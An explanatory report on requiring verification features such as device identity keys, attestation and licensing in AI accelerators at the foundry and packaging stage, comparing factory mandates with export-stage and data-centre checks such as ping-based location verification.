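# Requiring verification features in AI chips at the foundry and packaging stage

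## How an AI chip is made and given an identity

An AI accelerator is a chip, such as a data-centre GPU, that performs the huge amounts of arithmetic AI models need. Few companies design these chips and fewer still can manufacture the most advanced ones, which is one reason governments see them as a way to regulate AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) adds that outsiders can detect a large training run by its buildings and power draw, that a state can withhold chips from a buyer, and that the number of operations roughly measures what a model can do. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Such controls depend on somebody being able to tell where a chip went after its sale, but Ansari points out that they provide no way to do this.

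One proposed remedy is to build the means of checking into the chip. Under a factory mandate, foundries (companies that fabricate chips to other companies' designs) and packagers (companies that join finished pieces of silicon and memory into a usable chip and test it) would have to certify that every accelerator they make has specified features. These could be a unique identity, a way to prove that identity remotely, or functions that limit what the chip will do. Any function that lets an outside party verify or limit a chip's use is called a governance feature. How such a rule would work depends a good deal on when in production a chip gets its identity and who is handling it then.

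### From design file to server

AMD's Instinct MI355X, a data-centre accelerator from 2025, is a convenient example because AMD publishes much of its physical make-up. AMD is the designer, which means it owns the design and sells the product. Its engineers describe the circuits in a specialised programming language, license some ready-made blocks from other firms, and use software to turn all of this into a layout, a file that gives the shape and position of every transistor and wire. At this stage the designer can see and change everything except the insides of some licensed blocks. A root of trust is the small protected part of a chip that holds its secret key and checks the software that starts first. If the silicon is to have one, the layout has to include it. A later company in the chain can at most put a separate security chip beside the accelerator.

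The layout goes to the foundry, here TSMC of Taiwan, which uses it to make a set of masks, the stencils through which light prints each layer of the circuit on a silicon wafer. AMD's data sheet lists TSMC's 3-nanometre and 6-nanometre processes. According to NAND Research's *AMD Instinct MI350*, eight compute dies (a die is one rectangle of finished silicon) are made with the 3-nanometre process, and two dies that handle memory and communication are made with the 6-nanometre one. TSMC sees every shape on the chip but is not told what the shapes do. In principle, its staff could alter the masks to add a hardware trojan, a hidden malicious circuit. Because one set of masks prints every die of a design, the copies leave the process nominally alike. The layout can therefore include a place to store an identity, but it cannot make that identity different for each chip.

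Wafer test comes next and is the first step at which the dies can be treated individually. The foundry or a specialist test firm uses a machine to lower fine needles onto each die's contact pads and run a test program supplied by the designer. The needles carry signals both ways, so the machine can write to the die as well as read from it. Manufacturers routinely burn tiny fuses at this stage to switch off defective parts of a die.

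A packager then cuts up the wafer, discards the failed dies and joins the good ones together. On the MI355X, the compute dies sit on top of the two larger dies, and CoWoS-S, a TSMC packaging technique, connects these to stacks of fast memory from a separate memory maker. TSMC can therefore be both foundry and packager for the same product. Outside companies such as ASE and Amkor, known as OSATs (outsourced semiconductor assembly and test), do much of the other packaging and testing. A packager cannot practically change the circuits of a finished die, but it controls which dies go into which package and knows how many packages it has made.

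In final test, the test firm runs the finished package at working speed, loads firmware (the stored software that controls the chip's basic functions) and sorts the chips into grades. The firm has deep access to the chip at this point, often through debugging functions that the manufacturer later locks. In the last step, board assembly, contract manufacturers add power components, the memory that holds firmware and sometimes a security chip, and they could replace any of these. The MI355X is a module, and eight of them fit on a shared base board inside a server.

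Making a newer product may involve more companies. For the MI455X, AMD publishes a reference design for a 72-GPU rack, which other manufacturers build and sell under their own brands. AMD's data sheet for the MI355X names TSMC but none of the firms that test the chips or assemble the boards, so an outsider cannot use it alone to list the companies that a rule would bind.

### Serial numbers, fuses and fingerprints

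The oldest kind of identifier is a serial number on the outside of the package. It costs almost nothing, and anyone with a laser can copy it. What makes it useful is the record behind it. AMD's *Why Device Provenance Matters* describes a service through which a customer scans a barcode or enters a serial number and gets back a digitally signed list of the device's origins, down to the production lot, the wafer, the die's position on that wafer and the fabrication plant. AMD offers this against intellectual-property theft, export violations and overproduction, meaning extra chips that a factory makes beyond the order. The signature proves that AMD issued the record and that nobody has altered it. It does not tie the record to the object in the customer's hand, since a counterfeiter can print a real serial number on another chip. (AMD says that coverage begins with its silicon components; it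 does not list the accelerators by name.)

A number inside the silicon is harder to change. A one-time fuse is a tiny structure that stores a 0 or 1, and a pulse of current changes it permanently. A row of these fuses can hold a number that firmware reads out on request. The number survives relabelling and resale, but another machine that has obtained it can falsely report it as its own.

Some chips instead take their identity from small, random differences in manufacturing. No two transistors are exactly alike, and a circuit can amplify the difference. When a common type of memory cell powers on, for example, it settles to 0 or 1 depending on which half is slightly stronger. Several thousand such cells give a fingerprint that is nearly the same each time on one chip and very different on another. Engineers call this a physical unclonable function, or PUF. Heat and ageing flip a few cells,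 so the chip needs error correction. The corrected result can serve as a secret that exists only while the power is on, whereas an attacker with a microscope may be able to read fuses on a chip that is switched off. Someone at the factory still has to record which fingerprint belongs to which chip while the chip is on a trusted test bench.

The most useful identifier for remote checks is a device key, a secret number unique to one chip that the chip uses without revealing it. The key can come from fuses or from a PUF. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a security study of NVIDIA's H100 accelerator, reports that the H100's unique, unchangeable Device Identity Key is burned into fuses during manufacturing, and that only one security processor inside the GPU can access it.

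### How a chip proves its identity

Public-key signatures let a chip prove to an outsider that it holds a secret without revealing the secret. The signer has a private key for signing and a related public key that anyone can use to check signatures. In a toy example, the signer publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps 7 secret. To sign the message "2", the signer multiplies seven 2s together, which gives 128, and divides by 33. The remainder, 29, is the signature. Anyone can check it by multiplying three 29s together, which gives 24,389, and dividing by 33. The remainder is 2, the original message. With numbers this small, an outsider could work out the 7 by factoring 33 into 3 times 11. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, or a different arithmetic based on elliptic curves, and nobody knows a practical way to work out the private key from the public key with today's computers.

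A valid signature shows only that the signer holds a certain private key. To confirm that the key belongs to a genuine accelerator, the checker needs a certificate, a signed record in which an authority vouches for the key. A second authority may vouch for the first in another certificate, and so on up to a root certificate, which the checker has to trust from the start.

Attestation uses these parts to produce a signed statement by a chip about its identity and the firmware it runs. Today, a customer's program on a rented machine usually checks this statement to confirm that the GPU is genuine before handing over private data. Gu and colleagues reconstruct the exchange on the H100 as follows.

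1. The verifier collects five certificates. The GPU supplies two of them, one for its permanent identity key and one for the attestation key with which it signs reports. NVIDIA's driver software supplies the other three, which belong to the provisioning authority, the chip model and the root.
2. The verifier discards the root it has received and substitutes its own copy, because a corrupted driver could deliver a false root along with false certificates beneath it. It then checks every signature in the chain and asks an online NVIDIA service whether any certificate is subject to revocation, the announcement that a key or certificate no longer deserves trust.
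3. The verifier sends a challenge, a random number it has just generated, and asks for a report. The GPU's reply includes the firmware and driver versions and 64 measurement records. Each record holds a hash, a short digest that comes out differently if the component it describes has changed. The GPU signs the reply with its attestation key.
4. The verifier checks that signature against the attestation certificate and confirms that the reply contains the right random number. A report that somebody recorded last week would contain the wrong one.
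5. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's signed list of expected measurements and compares them with the report. One mismatch is enough to fail the GPU.

The GPU computes the attestation key from its fused secret and measurements of its early firmware, so different firmware leads to a different key. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the results that the company's checking software returns. They include whether the firmware identity in the certificate matches the one in the report, a unique device identifier, whether the GPU's protected start-up is on, and whether its debugging functions are open.

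A pass means that a chip with a genuine key answered the challenge and that its firmware is a version NVIDIA recognises. The reply contains no location, and a machine in one building could have relayed the challenge to a genuine GPU in another. Proposals for tracking chips therefore usually add some measure of distance or time.

Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues, writing for Intel and NVIDIA, describe a remote NVIDIA service that can do this work for the verifier. It accepts a GPU's report, makes the comparisons and returns a signed verdict. A customer who uses it relies on NVIDIA for both the certificate behind the chip and the judgement on the report. For NVIDIA's later Blackwell generation, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a check that also covers the server's main processor. The GPU and the processor each provide a signed report, and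 the GPU releases the keys for the protected session only after every check in the chain has passed.

### Where the key goes in

Provisioning is the production step in which a chip receives or generates its device key and the manufacturer records it. A test station can generate the secret key and write it into the chip's fuses, but whoever controls the station could keep a copy. Alternatively, the chip can generate the key pair internally and release only the public half. The secret never leaves the chip in that case, but the station still has to certify that the public key came from a real chip, and a dishonest operator could submit one from a computer imitating a chip.

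Provisioning at wafer test comes earliest and involves the fewest companies. Each die has its identity before it leaves for packaging, so a stolen or surplus die can at least be identified from the records. The drawbacks mostly involve record-keeping. Some dies fail later, and the manufacturer has to remove their keys from the list of valid ones. The key also identifies only one die, whereas an MI355X package contains ten dies plus memory.

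An identity assigned at final test can cover the whole package, including its grade. By then the dies have been shipped, possibly to another company in another country, and any that went missing on the way have no key and are not on any list of keys. The packager's test floor also becomes sensitive, because it holds either the secrets or the means to obtain certificates.

Provisioning a key at board assembly exposes it the most, because this stage involves more sites and contractors. The natural component to provision there is a separate security chip. Gu and colleagues describe a Microchip controller that helps check the GPU's firmware at start-up on boards that include it. A thief with soldering equipment can move a separate chip to another board, so on its own it does little to identify the accelerator next to it. A rule that binds only foundries and packagers would also not cover a key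 first provisioned at this stage.

It is less clear which station burns the key into the H100. Gu and colleagues place the step in silicon manufacturing and find that an NVIDIA provisioning authority signs the certificate, which is consistent with several stations. NVIDIA gives more detail about its networking hardware, which may be handled differently. For its switch trays, NVIDIA keeps the root authority in an internal service and a second authority at its headquarters, while each manufacturing facility has its own issuing authority that certifies devices directly. If one facility's authority were compromised, NVIDIA could in principle stop trusting that facility's certificates and keep trusting the others. For the BlueField-3, a network processor, NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes a device certificate stored in write-protected memory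 during production and further certificates that the device creates each time it starts.

Other parties can add their own certificates to the one a device receives at the factory. A specification from the Open Compute Project, an industry body for data-centre hardware, lets another party issue a certificate for a device that ships with a key its vendor endorses. Support for this varies even within NVIDIA's products. The BlueField-3 has spare slots for customers' certificates, but NVIDIA does not support outside attestation certificates on the external security chips it documents alongside its switches. The section "Who would hold the keys and the records" covers who ought to hold these authorities.

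### What NVIDIA and AMD accelerators already contain

Chipmakers say their chips already have much of what identity and attestation require. NVIDIA says its data-centre GPUs have authenticated their firmware since the V100, several generations ago. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) covers Blackwell and the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. It describes a root of trust on the die, a key fused onto the GPU and a start-up process that runs only firmware signed by NVIDIA, as well as the remote attestation that these parts make possible.

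AMD publishes less detail. Its data sheet for the MI350 series lists secure boot, secure update and recovery, and "Platform-Level DICE Identity & Attestation" that verifies a GPU's authenticity. DICE is an industry method for deriving keys from a device secret and measurements of the firmware, similar to the H100's method. The data sheet doesn't specify where the secret is stored or at which production step it is added, and "platform-level" could mean that part of the mechanism is outside the GPU. For the newer MI400 series, AMD (2026) announced secure boot, encrypted links between GPUs, and other hardware protections.

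The two companies have also worked on a common part called Caliptra, a root-of-trust block that any chip designer may build into a processor. Its specification is public, and its circuit design and firmware are open source. CHIPS Alliance (2025), which hosts Caliptra, names AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA as founders. Caliptra matters to a factory mandate because a regulator could require a published design that outsiders can read, whereas NVIDIA's own security firmware is mostly closed. Gu and colleagues had to infer much of what they report by intercepting traffic between the driver and the GPU.

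NVIDIA built attestation for tenants, to protect their data from the server's operator, rather than for the parties a mandate would serve. It is part of a mode called confidential computing, which has to be switched on and also needs particular Intel or AMD processors. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) notes that many rented accelerators give ordinary tenants no access to the vendor's attestation, and proposes a substitute that resembles a PUF in software. A program measures how long each group of a GPU's processing cores takes to reach each region of memory, and uses the resulting table of delays as evidence of which physical machine it is running on. The method needs no vendor key, and the same certificate can include network measurements that suggest the machine's rough location.

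NVIDIA also excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the threats that the mode addresses. That gap may be tolerable for a tenant worried about a cloud company's staff, but a regulator would worry about the chip's owner, who can take the hardware to a laboratory and spend months on it. The section "What happens when a chip's keys are extracted" covers the consequences.

### Three levels of factory mandate

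The term "factory mandate" covers quite different proposals, so it helps to group them by what the factory would have to certify.

An identity mandate requires each accelerator to carry a unique identifier, which could be as simple as a number fused into the chip. The factory must report the identifier, presumably to a registry (a database of chips with their identifiers, owners and locations). A foundry or packager could certify most of this from its own records, since it already knows the lot, the wafer and the count. AMD's provenance service suggests that designers already collect such data. The record would show that a chip exists and who received it first, but it would do little to expose later copies of the number.

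Under an attestation mandate, each chip would also have to hold a device key and be able to sign a challenge. The factory would certify that the key was provisioned, that its certificate is valid, and perhaps that the chip's debugging functions are locked. NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell chips appear to meet the technical requirements already, so the mandate would mainly add outside scrutiny of provisioning and a duty to make the check available to someone other than the tenant.

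A use-limiting mandate goes further and requires the chip to refuse certain work. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes an elaborate version, in which a second processor would sit between the AI chip and the outside world. Both would be inside an enclosure that erases its secrets if anyone tampers with it. The second processor could require a valid licence for large computations, or stop the chip unless it can verify that it is near a trusted landmark. It could also block the chip if the owner fails to install a firmware update about every three months.

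No accelerator maker ships this. Ansari rates on-chip operation counting, which many such limits depend on, as still needing research, and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment. The security circuitry would take up little silicon. One design that Ansari describes uses 10,000 small security blocks of fewer than 40,000 transistors each, for a total of at most 400 million, or half of one per cent of the 80 billion on an H100. But there is no working prototype that can withstand a hostile owner. The H100 does have counters that track its operations, but NVIDIA meant them for debugging and firmware can access them, and Ansari considers them the weakest basis for enforcement against an adversary.

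Attestation and limits on use are harder to separate in hardware than on paper. In the proposal from Petrie and colleagues, the same processor does both jobs. Owners could use it only to prove claims about their chips, with enforcement as an option in its firmware. Something similar may be true of chips already on sale. If a GPU starts only with firmware signed by NVIDIA, NVIDIA can change the chip's behaviour, within the limits of its circuits, by signing a new version. The factory's certificate describes the chip only as it was when it left the factory. The section "Features fixed in the chip or changeable by firmware" covers this problem.

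## The case for requiring the features at the factory

Supporters of a factory mandate point out that very few companies make advanced accelerators, while a great many buy them. TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a comparison of proposals for enforcing international AI agreements. No other company matches TSMC's scale in the type of packaging these chips need. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the fast memory that goes beside the compute dies, and only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines used in the most advanced factories. Governments that could set conditions for these companies would reach every new accelerator those companies help to make, without having to find the buyers.

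Finding the buyers of AI chips is hard. Epoch AI, a research group that follows AI computing, counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, according to figures cited by Koopmanschap and Barten. It could trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the rest, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Knowing who owns a chip also isn't enough to locate it. Epoch's catalogue of data centres, which covers only large sites, accounts for about 15 per cent of the chips. Satellite images reliably show data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

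A count at the factory has no such lower limit, because it registers chips one at a time. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect tracking new chips to keep working even if the computing power needed for a dangerous model falls. They expect the search for hidden data centres to fail first. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also prefer to follow the chips "rather than hoping to detect secret data centers". They argue that the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor, and that developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites, which makes any single building less revealing.

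The same argument applies to diplomacy. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Aarne, Fist and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, points out that a few allied countries contain the whole supply chain for the most advanced AI chips, so "only a small number of countries would need to coordinate" to get a feature into all of them. The report names Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan.

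These arguments apply only to new chips from the present suppliers, not to chips already sold or made elsewhere, which the section "Which chips a factory mandate would miss" covers. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) argue in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* that concentration is also one reason it is difficult to verify that a chip's hardware is sound, since outsiders have few places to look and little independent knowledge to compare.

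### Why supporters want the feature in the silicon

Anyone can replace a label, and whoever runs a server can delete a monitoring program from it. Firmware is harder to remove because many accelerators refuse to start with firmware that the designer has not signed. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) proposes using this for a form of offline licensing, in which a chip needs a signed permission to keep working. A firmware update could add it to existing chips within a year if they check the firmware's signature, refuse to go back to an older version, and have secure memory that keeps its contents when the power is off. Public documentation suggests that the H100 has all three features.

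According to the same paper, a licence enforced this way is still open to physical attack unless the hardware changes too. Its sequel, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), proposes building thousands of separate checks into the circuits of future chips, a design discussed in the section "Features fixed in the chip or changeable by firmware".

The factory matters on either route, because firmware can enforce a rule only if the silicon underneath checks signatures, and the foundry has to build those circuits into the die. A government that wants to govern chips by firmware in 2030 therefore needs chips sold before then to have the three features. This is probably the strongest part of the case for acting at the factory. Including features that no government ever uses takes only a little silicon and some engineering, whereas features left out can't be added to the chip later.

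Features built in at the factory are harder to remove, but not impossible. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, writes that hardware-security specialists generally accept that an owner with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its attestation and firmware checks. He argues that most such attacks damage the chip in ways an inspector could see, so he combines on-chip features with inspections. This approach depends on factories building those features in.

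### Shavit's scheme: a list of chips and a sample of inspections

Shavit's plan is meant to let governments check whether anyone, including another government with skilled hackers, has broken agreed rules on large training runs. It relies on evidence that AI chips would collect as they run.

During training, each accelerator's memory holds a portion of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Shavit proposes that the chip's firmware briefly freeze the chip at random moments and copy that portion to the owner's storage. The firmware would also compute a hash of the copy and either store the hash on the chip or send it, signed, to a server that the inspecting governments trust. The moments have to be random because an owner who knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just before each copy. The owner would also keep a full record of each training run, including the data,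 settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors could later ask for the weights behind a hash and check whether the recorded run would have produced them. To protect trade secrets, they would do this on a computer cluster that both sides trust.

The inspectors would visit only a random sample of chips. At each one they would confirm that the serial number matched the chip they had asked for, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering. The number of chips they need follows from a short calculation. Let *q* be the probability that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence of the forbidden run. If inspectors examine *s* chips, they miss the run with probability (1 − *q*)^*s*. To catch it with probability *p*, they need

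*s* = log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *q*).

One of Shavit's projected runs takes about 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second by his measure, so the run needs 1.47 million chip-days, or 49,000 chips working for a month. If the world has 10 million accelerators, that is 0.49 per cent of them. If each chip saves its weights once every ten days on average, about 95 per cent of the chips in the run will do so at least once in the month, so *q* is about 0.47 per cent. For a 90 per cent chance of catching the run, inspectors need to examine about 490 chips a month, or 6,000 a year. With Epoch's present count of 20 million chips, the number roughly doubles.

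Smaller runs require far more inspections. Catching a run the size of GPT-3's in the same scenario with 10 million chips would require inspecting 2.4 million chips a year. For runs of around 10²⁵ operations, Shavit estimates 232,000 inspections a year, assuming chips three times as fast as the H100. He assumes each inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, so this would take 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

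These figures all assume that the inspectors sample from a complete list. An owner with 49,000 unlisted accelerators could do the month-long run entirely on those chips, and *q* would be zero however many listed chips the inspectors visited. An owner willing to wait a year would need only about 4,000 unlisted chips. The list therefore has to be almost complete, and Shavit wants to start it where the chips are made.

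In 2023, fewer than two dozen facilities worldwide could make chips at 14 nanometres or below, the size that efficient training chips use. Shavit suggests that outsiders monitor the production lines there, perhaps with continuous video of the key machines, as nuclear inspectors do at fuel plants. The outsiders would detect new factories by tracking sales of lithography equipment. Packaging happens in more places, so he asks for a chain of custody, in which each company that receives wafers or dies would be responsible for any that went missing before it passed them on. A directory would link each finished chip's unique identifier to its buyer, and owners would have to report resales and damaged chips. The sampled inspections would also test the directory, since an owner who had secretly sold a chip could not produce it.

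Chip designers would have to make the chip's evidence believable. Shavit asks them for an identifier that nobody can change, a reliable block on unsigned firmware, and a root of trust that resists key theft by outside measurements of the chip, such as its power use. Designers would sign only firmware that does the logging. He also wants their roots of trust to be open source, as Caliptra is. An international consortium of governments would run the supply-chain part, because no single country could.

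Much of the plan still lacks a working method. Shavit defines what a secure check of a training record would have to achieve but leaves inventing one to later research. He also knows of no straightforward way for a chip to tell AI training from other work such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt from logging at first. The factory count and the directory could go ahead without solutions to these logging problems, but on their own they would show only who has the chips.

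### What other proposals ask of each company

CNAS's January report criticises export controls as too blunt and too hard to enforce. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a later CNAS working paper, repeats that controls on AI chips are difficult to target well. The January report proposes a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would check that the firmware was valid and up to date and, where the rules required it, that the chip held a current operating licence. The licence would work like a software product key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. If either check failed, the module would stop the chip. CNAS does not want the module to report secretly on users. Owners would prove particular claims, such as how much computation a training run used, without handing over the underlying data.

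CNAS relies mainly on incentives to get designers to build in the features. The US Commerce Department would promise designers better access to export markets if they included specified features, for instance by relaxing its usual refusal to license sales to lower-risk customers in China. A working group under NIST, the US standards agency, would aim to get the features into all export-controlled data-centre AI chips. Security would tighten in stages, starting with firmware licences on chips bound for risky destinations, then moving to hardware that reveals tampering, and finally to hardware that resists tampering well enough to reduce the need for inspections.

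In the same year, RAND, an American research organisation, published a study by Kulp and colleagues that describes two mechanisms in more detail. The first is offline licensing, which in the version Ansari summarises would cut a GPU to 1 per cent of its computing performance when its licence ran out. Intel already sells processors on a loosely similar basis, locking some functions until the customer pays. The second mechanism, Fixed Set, would let a chip communicate at high speed only with a pre-authorised group of other chips, so that a buyer could not combine many small purchases into one large cluster.

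*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes the three parts that Kulp and colleagues say any licensing system needs: a licence, a meter, and an action that slows the chip down. The meter could count hours, energy, arithmetic operations or bytes moved to and from memory, and modern GPUs already track many of these. Fixed Set now looks like the weaker of RAND's two ideas. Ansari rates such limits inside the chip as speculative and cites a warning that new methods can spread large training runs over links with a hundredth of the usual bandwidth.

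Scher and Thiergart consider a US–China agreement under which new chips would prove their location remotely, and existing chips would do so through a second processor added beside them. This works only if factories make chips with the right mechanisms and enough protection against tampering. The weak point is the chip's private key, since anyone who extracted it could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

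Koopmanschap and Barten want each new accelerator tracked from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored facility. Any factory would have to stop production if inspectors could not track its output. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility, not law, commerce or national sovereignty. A rule that could close a TSMC plant would probably meet the most resistance on those grounds.

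The table shows where the work would fall. A dash means that the proposal, in outline, gives that company no task of its own.

| Proposal | Foundry | Packager | Designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Let outsiders monitor production and count chips | Keep a chain of custody for wafers and dies | Burn in a permanent identifier, block unsigned firmware, protect keys |
| CNAS | — | — | Develop a hardened security module in return for easier exports |
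| RAND | — | — | Build in licence checks or limits on fast links |
| Scher and Thiergart | Accept monitoring | — | By implication, build the mechanisms into new chips |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | Accept tracking of every accelerator, or stop production | Accept tracking through testing and packaging | — |

None of the five clearly requires a foundry or packager to certify that a chip contains a working feature. They mostly require the factories to let others count chips, and leave the engineering to the designers. Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of eight proposals for international agreements, including Scher and Thiergart's, shows a similar pattern. Seven include a registry of chip locations and six include production tracking, but only four rely on verification mechanisms in the chip and three on factory inspections.

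A factory mandate would thus add a duty that the literature largely takes for granted. Chip designers are also few and understand their chips far better, but there are reasons to place the duty on the factory instead. The foundry and the packager keep their own counts of wafers and packages, which would provide an independent check if a designer left chips out of its records to sell them secretly. New designers also appear more often than new advanced foundries. A rule for foundries would cover a start-up's first accelerator, or one that a cloud company designs for its own use, even if the regulator had never heard of the project. The foundry could also refuse to print a design that lacked the feature.

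These reasons are strongest for counting and identifying chips. The foundry does not know what a chip's circuits do, so if it signed a claim that the chip limits its own use, it would be relying largely on the designer's word and test program.

### The features that treaties need most are the least ready

Ansari's review of 20 governance mechanisms most directly challenges all these plans. It finds that the mechanisms most needed to verify a treaty are also the least mature, including on-chip metering, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and hardware off-switches. If so, a factory mandate would require companies to install features that nobody has yet made to work.

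Ansari sorts mechanisms into four grades. "Currently deployable" means production systems or working prototypes exist. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no fundamental research. Those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are only concepts. Where published sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious grade. The grades come from a literature review, not tests on chips, so they are best read as a summary of what engineers and policy researchers had published by early 2026.

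A chip registry that tracks each accelerator from fabrication to destruction is rated "near-term", partly because so few factories make the chips. Analysis of existing customs data is already deployable, and it can expose suspicious trade routes but doesn't identify individual chips.

To check a chip's location, servers at known places send it a challenge and time its replies. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is near. Ansari rates the software version as near-term and cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that several dozen servers would be enough, at a cost of less than a million dollars over several years. Ansari rates a hardware version with strong protection against tampering as still requiring R&D.

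Ansari grades on-chip metering of computation as requiring R&D in every form. Remote attestation is near-term if it builds on what chipmakers already sell, but requires R&D if it has to withstand a state that owns the chips. Ansari does not grade factory certification separately. The closest proposal is to control chip production as regulators control drug production, under Good Manufacturing Practice rules, and Ansari grades a comprehensive system of that kind as near-term too.

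Supporters can reply that a mandate could start with identity and add attestation and limits on use as they mature. The treaty drafted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) follows roughly this order. A coalition led by the United States and China would track new chips through the concentrated supply chain from the beginning. Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, about $500,000 worth in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chip would later reduce the number of inspections. Scher and Thiergart likewise say that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if countries let them in.

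The reply is persuasive for registries, which need little more than an identifier and an honest count. Shavit's inspectors would begin by comparing a serial number with a list. The reply is less persuasive for the later stages. If the first rule required only a number in fuses, chips made under it might lack the circuits that later firmware would need, and the second stage would have to wait for a new generation of hardware. To avoid this, the first rule would have to include at least the three features that firmware licensing depends on, which would bring it close to an attestation mandate. NVIDIA's current chips already seem to qualify, so the main effects would be an independent count and the same minimum for every other designer.

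CNAS argues that once a government has mandated the security features, "they need not be used immediately", and that they would allow a quick response if the risks from AI grew. This is an advantage if developing a feature takes years and a crisis might leave only months. But companies would have to install, and buyers would have to accept, a capability before anyone had settled its eventual use.

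## The case for checking chips at export or in the data centre instead

A government that mainly wants to know where accelerators go may not need to impose new requirements on factories. It could instead make the companies that handle finished chips responsible for checks: the designer, which has records of its keys and first buyers; the exporter, which files the paperwork; and the operator, which has the chips in its racks. NVIDIA's recent accelerators can already sign a challenge. A rule that relied on this could cover chips on sale now and many sold earlier, whereas a rule requiring a new circuit would cover only future designs. The foundry also wouldn't have to vouch for circuits it doesn't understand.

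Most of the detailed work on this route concerns US export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces them, needs to find out when a chip has left its approved site. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe methods that could be in place within about a year. They favour those that companies can mostly carry out themselves, because BIS has a small budget and outdated technology. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the agency for fiscal year 2027, but they think this would not fully solve these problems.

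### Timing a chip's reply

A ping-based location check adds a clock to attestation. A landmark, the server at a known place that sends the challenge, times how long the chip takes to return its signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second and have to go there and back. If the reply takes *t* seconds, the chip is at most

*d* = 200,000 × *t* / 2

kilometres away.

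Suppose a licence allows a chip in Singapore, and a landmark server there receives the chip's reply 10 milliseconds after querying it. If the signals travelled over fibre, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres. A round trip to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds over fibre. Radio links are faster than fibre, so a cautious verifier would assume that signals travel at the full speed of light, but even then the round trip would take at least 17 milliseconds.

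Slow routers, indirect cables and the time a chip takes to sign its reply can make the chip look farther away than it is, but never nearer. An owner therefore gains nothing by relaying the challenge to a GPU elsewhere, because the relay adds its own delay. These delays also make the estimate less precise, since each unexplained millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the possible distance. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) put the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, or about a third of a millisecond. That is more than enough to tell Singapore from China, but not to show which side of the Chinese border a chip in northern Vietnam is on.

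Scher and Thiergart point out the risk of key theft. A chip also can't respond to the check without power or an outside connection. When a chip doesn't respond, someone has to find out whether it was smuggled, has broken, or is in a cluster that its owner keeps off the internet for security. Avellar and Grunewald add that the method provides little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse.

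CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, is the most direct assessment of such checks as an export-control tool. It compares methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability, and concludes that a centralised ping system, with physical inspections to follow up leads, would be the most robust and feasible option. It ranks pings above other ways of locating a device, and above inventory software, video inspections and inspections by mail. Pings also cost less than visits and scale better.

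CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and expects the system to generate leads and make smuggling more expensive. It also warns that location checks have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. Ansari cites an estimate of under a million dollars, which seems small beside CSET's wording because it covers only the landmarks. The system also needs people to record where each chip should be and investigate chips that don't respond.

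CSET wants a single body to be responsible for knowing where each chip is supposed to be and checking that it is there, even if the chip changes hands several times. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. Companies would at first choose their own method, and BIS could later require whichever worked best. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmarks and reporting servers, to avoid conflicts of interest.

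### Inspectors, paperwork and returned chips

Avellar and Grunewald describe six ways to check a chip's location, including pings. The least demanding is to trace the documents for a random sample of exported chips from the manufacturer to the final building. Avellar and Grunewald rate this low on effectiveness because people can forge documents and hide behind complicated company structures.

Resale makes export controls harder to enforce. A few large distributors, such as TD Synnex and Ingram Micro, supply a scattered network of small resellers around the world, and nobody has a full view of it. The exporter's duty is also weakest here. NVIDIA and server makers are liable for what a reseller does with the chips only if they had "knowledge" of the diversion, although they are not allowed to ignore warning signs. US law applies to foreign resellers, but investigators may need a foreign government's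 help to see their records.

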